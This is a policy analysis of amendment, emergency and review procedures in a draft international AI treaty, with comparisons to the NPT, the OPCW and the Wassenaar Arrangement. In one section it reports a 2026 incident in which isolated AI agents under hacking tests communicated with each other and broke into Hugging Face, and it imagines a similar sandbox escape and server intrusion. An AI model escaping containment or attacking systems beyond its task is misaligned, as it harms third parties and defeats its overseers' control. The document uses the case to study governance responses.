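The most detailed revision rules are in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, and the treaty would ban its development. The treaty's drafters say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. The new agency would have sweeping powers from the first day, so it would not start narrow and grow. But the treaty combines several methods of revision that a narrower one could borrow.

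*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, models its proposed agency on the OPCW. All members would meet at least once a year. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members would sit on an Executive Council, and a Director-General would lead a technical staff.

The draft would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Developers would have to report training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations in advance, and could do smaller ones freely.

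Article XIV governs changes to the treaty, and distinguishes amendments from technical changes.

Any state can propose an amendment to the main text, but members consider it only if at least a third of them agree to, and it takes effect only when every member has accepted it. This is stricter than the NPT's amendment rule, the strictest of the five treaties compared earlier. If the Executive Council recommends the proposal, it can pass by a faster route, taking effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so silence counts as agreement.

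The draft seems to have taken this faster route from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses it for technical changes, but left out the convention's procedure for overcoming objections. If a member of the convention objects within the 90 days, the proposal goes to the next conference, where two-thirds of those voting can still pass it. Under the AI draft, one objection appears to be enough to defeat a proposal.

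Technical changes are much easier. The staff can propose new definitions and methods of implementation, and the Council can approve them by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. None of the five permanent members has a veto. The Council can act with ten members present, so six votes could be enough.

The Director-General can also act alone if delay would be a security risk, immediately changing the limits on training, the size of computer cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

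*Article XIV* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty requires a review conference three years after it takes effect and every three years after that. The wording closely follows the NPT's, but the interval is shorter because AI changes quickly. According to the commentary, the interval may need to be shorter still.

The commentary's case for review conferences is weak. It cites the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that reviews can let hard-to-amend treaties grow. But NPT reviews mostly added promises, while the IAEA's Board wrote the stricter inspection rules. The draft's own Council and staff are closer to the IAEA model, which worked better.

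A better argument for requiring unanimity to amend the treaty is that it also prevents members from weakening it. The drafters worried about short-term pressure to relax the limits. However, the unanimity rule does not protect the most important limit, the one on training, because the Council can raise or lower it by a simple majority.

### An incident under the draft treaty

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

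Suppose something similar happens fourteen months after the draft treaty takes effect. A company has trained a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the legal maximum, and properly reported the training. During a security test, several hundred agents running on the model escape their isolated network and break into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the company has not exceeded any limit.

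| Route | Who has to agree | Earliest effect | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change | The Director-General | The same day, for 30 days | Lower the training limit to 3 × 10²³, so that nobody else can train a model this large |
| Pause order | The agency | Once monitoring of a training run shows worrying behaviour | Stop the company's next training run, or all runs of the same kind |
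| Technical change | A majority of the Council | After a day of seeking consensus | Make the lower limit permanent; revise the tests that models must undergo |
| Amendment recommended by the Council | No member objects | About three months | Give the agency authority over security tests of AI agents |
| Ordinary amendment | Every member accepts | Probably years | The same |
| Review conference | The draft does not specify | 22 months | Record an agreed reading of the treaty; set up a working group; ask for an amendment |

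The agency could also test the model, since the draft lets it require evaluations of any model from a reported training run. The results would help the Council decide whether 3 × 10²³ was a sensible limit.

Other governments would find it harder to act against the company's home state. Any of them could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. But the Council can order extra monitoring or call for sanctions only if it finds a violation, and there may not be one in this case.

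States would also dispute which changes are technical and which are amendments. Suppose the Council voted to require that companies run such tests only in facilities the agency had approved. Supporters would call this a method of implementation, while opponents would say it altered the purpose of an article and so required an amendment. Article XIV does not say who decides. Opponents would have a strong incentive to insist on an amendment, because any one state can defeat one. Russia and Iran made much the same argument in 2018 against giving the OPCW the job of identifying attackers.

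By the time of the review conference, the emergency would be long over, and the annual meeting of all members would have discussed it at least once. Members might still use the review to consider a broader question, such as whether a treaty about training should also cover what companies do with finished models. But the review is the slowest way of responding, and the draft does not explain how members would reach a decision there.

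A narrow AI body without an executive council or a powerful director would have only what is listed in the last few rows of the table. Existing institutions have even less. After an incident, the UN's scientific panel could describe it in a yearly report and governments could raise it at the next Global Dialogue, but no one at either could order a company to do anything.

### How far AI moves between reviews

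The incident tests how quickly members could respond to a single event, but steady progress can make a rule obsolete without any event to alert them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued for *t* years, the cost would fall by a factor of 13ᵗ. The table shows how the cost of a task that starts at $1 million would change.

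| Time without a change in the rules | Fall in cost | Cost of the same task | Example of this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | $810,000 | The Director-General's emergency change |
| 90 days | 1.9-fold | $530,000 | An amendment that nobody rejects |
| 1 year | 13-fold | $77,000 | An annual meeting |
| 3 years | About 2,200-fold | $455 | The draft treaty's reviews |
| 5 years | About 370,000-fold | $2.70 | NPT reviews |

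Nobody knows whether the rate will hold for five years, and small differences in it would lead to large differences in cost over that time. At fivefold a year, the cost would fall by a factor of 125 in three years and about 3,100 in five. Despite this uncertainty, members would be reviewing rules written for a very different technology.

What happens to a fixed threshold over time depends on what it measures. Suppose a treaty applies to any system that reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability. After three years, the threshold would still cover the same abilities, but many more people could afford to use systems that had them, so a body set up to watch a handful of companies might have to watch thousands.

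A limit on training operations has the opposite problem, since it would miss increasingly capable models. Epoch's figure can't be applied directly to such a limit because it measures what users pay to get a result. That price falls partly because chips get cheaper, which does not reduce the operations needed to train a model. Suppose instead that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability only threefold a year. If a model needs 10²⁴ operations when the treaty takes effect, the most the draft allows, an equally capable model would need about 4 × 10²² after three years and 4 × 10²¹ after five.

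Under the draft treaty, anyone could train the five-year version without even reporting it, because training would take fewer than 10²² operations. The number of operations needed would fall below that limit after about four years and two months. A three-year review would come in time to prevent this, if members could agree on a lower limit, but a five-year review would be too late. If the number did fall 13-fold a year, it would drop below the limit in less than two years, before either review.

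The draft treaty would slow this by restricting research into better training methods, though according to its commentary some progress would continue. A treaty without such restrictions would do nothing to slow it.

A fixed limit can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies and universities can afford larger training runs, and more of them would exceed the limit with models that nobody considers dangerous. Defenders may also learn to deal with an ability that was alarming when the treaty was written. So members need to be able to raise or lower a limit, and sometimes replace it with a different kind.

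This is a strong reason not to leave technical limits to any conference of governments, whether it meets every five years or every year. Heim and Koessler's interval of a couple of months is more realistic. Diplomats could not negotiate a text that often, but officials with technical staff could.

Other parts of a treaty go out of date more slowly. Three years, rather than two months, is a reasonable interval for reviewing how members divide the costs, who sits on the council and whether inspectors may enter a data centre.

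### What reviews could do for an AI body

The first argument for scheduled reviews is that their dates are set in advance. Under the Council of Europe convention, somebody has to decide that a meeting is necessary, and a government that asks for one after an incident may appear to be accusing another. A fixed calendar avoids this and gives governments a reason to assign staff and prepare proposals in years when AI is not their main concern.

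A scheduled review date also helps people outside government. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that tests should be designed around the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act. His example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such a trial takes time to plan and run, and if researchers knew the date, they could aim to finish before governments were due to review that risk.

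Scheduled reviews also make it easier to start an AI body. A government that will not accept inspections of its AI companies today may accept a clause that lets members discuss the subject in three years. Governments that doubt the dangers can sign too, because the review gives them a chance to argue for relaxing the rules. This matters more for AI than it did for older weapons, since people disagree so widely about where the technology is going.

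However, scheduling a review does not guarantee a useful meeting. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for their 2026 review but never adopted an agenda. Evidence does not always settle arguments either. The UK's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can alter the results considerably. Under consensus, a government can block a conclusion it dislikes by continuing to say that the evidence is uncertain.

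Promising a later review can harm the initial negotiations. Negotiators short of time can put off every difficult question until the review, and states that want a stronger body may accept this because a fixed review date looks like a concession. But those states may have less to bargain with once the treaty is in force. The non-nuclear states lost bargaining power in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely in return for promises.

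The greatest difficulty is that the burden of growth would fall mostly on the same few governments. Reviews of the older treaties have tended to add measures that required little of the major powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) calls the United States and China the two leading AI powers, and an AI body could hardly acquire serious authority without affecting companies in both. If its reviews followed the pattern of earlier ones, they could add a standard form for reporting incidents, shared testing methods or a small office, but would be much less likely to add the power to stop a training run.

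Supporters of reviews could answer that AI accidents resemble nuclear accidents more than weapons programmes. No government wants its own companies' AI agents to break into its hospitals, so even rivals have reasons to share what went wrong. This shared interest makes incident reporting the most promising thing for an early review to add. But a report of an AI failure might reveal how a leading model works, and governments treat those models as military and commercial assets, while reactor operators have fewer such secrets to protect.

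Even the modest additions would have some value. A reporting form adopted at the first review could provide evidence for the second, much as nuclear regulators use each round of national reports to prepare questions for the next. But members might adopt the form, declare the review a success and then neglect to fill it in, as most members of the Biological Weapons Convention did for decades.

### Choosing the terms of a review clause

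How often to hold reviews is the most visible choice, but frequent reviews alone achieve little. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. Its members meet every year to update detailed technical lists, but they decide by consensus, and Russia has used this to obstruct updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members have had to introduce controls outside the arrangement.

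An AI body could sensibly hold a full review every three years and a shorter meeting every year. The treaty should also set a low threshold, such as a third of members, for calling a special meeting after a serious incident. One early proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI, which Maas and Villalobos attribute to Kemp and others, similarly combined a broad assessment every three years with quick reports on urgent subjects in between. More frequent full reviews would mainly burden small countries, which already struggle to staff existing meetings.

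**The decision rule** matters more. Consensus would let any member veto the body's growth, even one with no AI industry and an unrelated grievance. Under a plain two-thirds vote, countries without advanced AI companies could outvote the few that have them, and those few could then refuse to comply or leave. Members of the nuclear safety convention avoided a vote in 2015 partly for this reason, and Syria kept the OPCW's investigators out despite the vote of June 2018.

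A double majority might work better, with decisions requiring the support of two-thirds of all members and a majority of the states with the largest AI computing capacity. If there were five such states, two of them could not block a decision that the other three supported. Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA and the OPCW, which reserve seats for technically advanced states while giving every region representation. The United States or China would be unlikely to obey an intrusive rule it had voted against, but neither could on its own stop the others from adopting an agreed interpretation of the treaty, a reporting form or a budget.

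The body's technical staff or a panel of independent experts should write the first draft and send it to members several months before each review. The UN's scientific panel could provide the evidence for it. Its experts should be able to report disagreements, because requiring consensus would only move the veto to an earlier stage.

Good staff will be hard to hire because AI companies pay far more than international organisations. Wasil and colleagues suggest that technical people may prefer an institution with a positive purpose to one that only polices others. A body that also helped countries use AI safely might recruit more easily, and would give poorer countries a reason to join.

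Negotiators tend to give less thought to what happens if members agree on nothing, although this determines who is under pressure to compromise. The NPT and CCW reviews showed that states content with the old rules have the advantage if those rules continue by default, while an expiring mandate favours whoever would least mind losing it.

A third option is for the rules to tighten automatically unless members stop them. For instance, the treaty could cut the limit on training operations to a third of its previous level every year unless a majority of the council voted to keep it unchanged. The limit would then keep catching models of the same ability even if every review failed, assuming the threefold yearly gain used earlier. If progress were slower, the limit would soon catch harmless models, and governments would have a reason to come to the council and vote. Scholefield and colleagues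 report a similar idea in a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, who would require developers to show that a system is safe instead of requiring regulators to prove that it is dangerous.

Governments with large AI industries would probably resist an automatic reduction at first, but it would be easier to get agreed in the founding negotiation than at a review, where the states that benefited from a fixed limit could block it.

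Under the draft treaty's emergency power, by contrast, the Director-General's change expires after 30 days unless the Council votes to keep it, so absent or undecided members help restore the looser rule. If the change stood unless a majority rejected it, those members would help keep the stricter rule, but one official would have more power.

The growth of the IAEA's and the OPCW's powers depended most on **what each body could do between reviews**. An AI body would need at least the authority to collect incident reports, ask for tests and revise its technical definitions.

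The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that more authority requires more trust, and suggests two ways to reduce the trust needed. Members could give the central body only the job of setting the limits, and make separate arrangements for checking compliance. Or the United States and China could begin with a treaty between themselves and bring in others later. The American and Russian commission that oversaw the New START treaty is a partial precedent for the second idea, since two governments can settle technical questions without persuading 190 others. But because the commission had only two members, Russia's absence was enough to stop its work. Wasil and colleagues record that by early 2023 Russia had not attended a session since October 2021, and it then suspended its participation in the treaty.

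A less ambitious compromise would let the staff adjust technical limits within a range that the treaty sets, for example by up to a factor of ten a year in either direction. That would nearly match even the rate that Epoch AI estimated. The council could reverse any change by majority, and larger changes would need its approval beforehand. Governments would know in advance how much officials could change without them, and the review conference could spend its time on whether to widen the range and the body's other powers.
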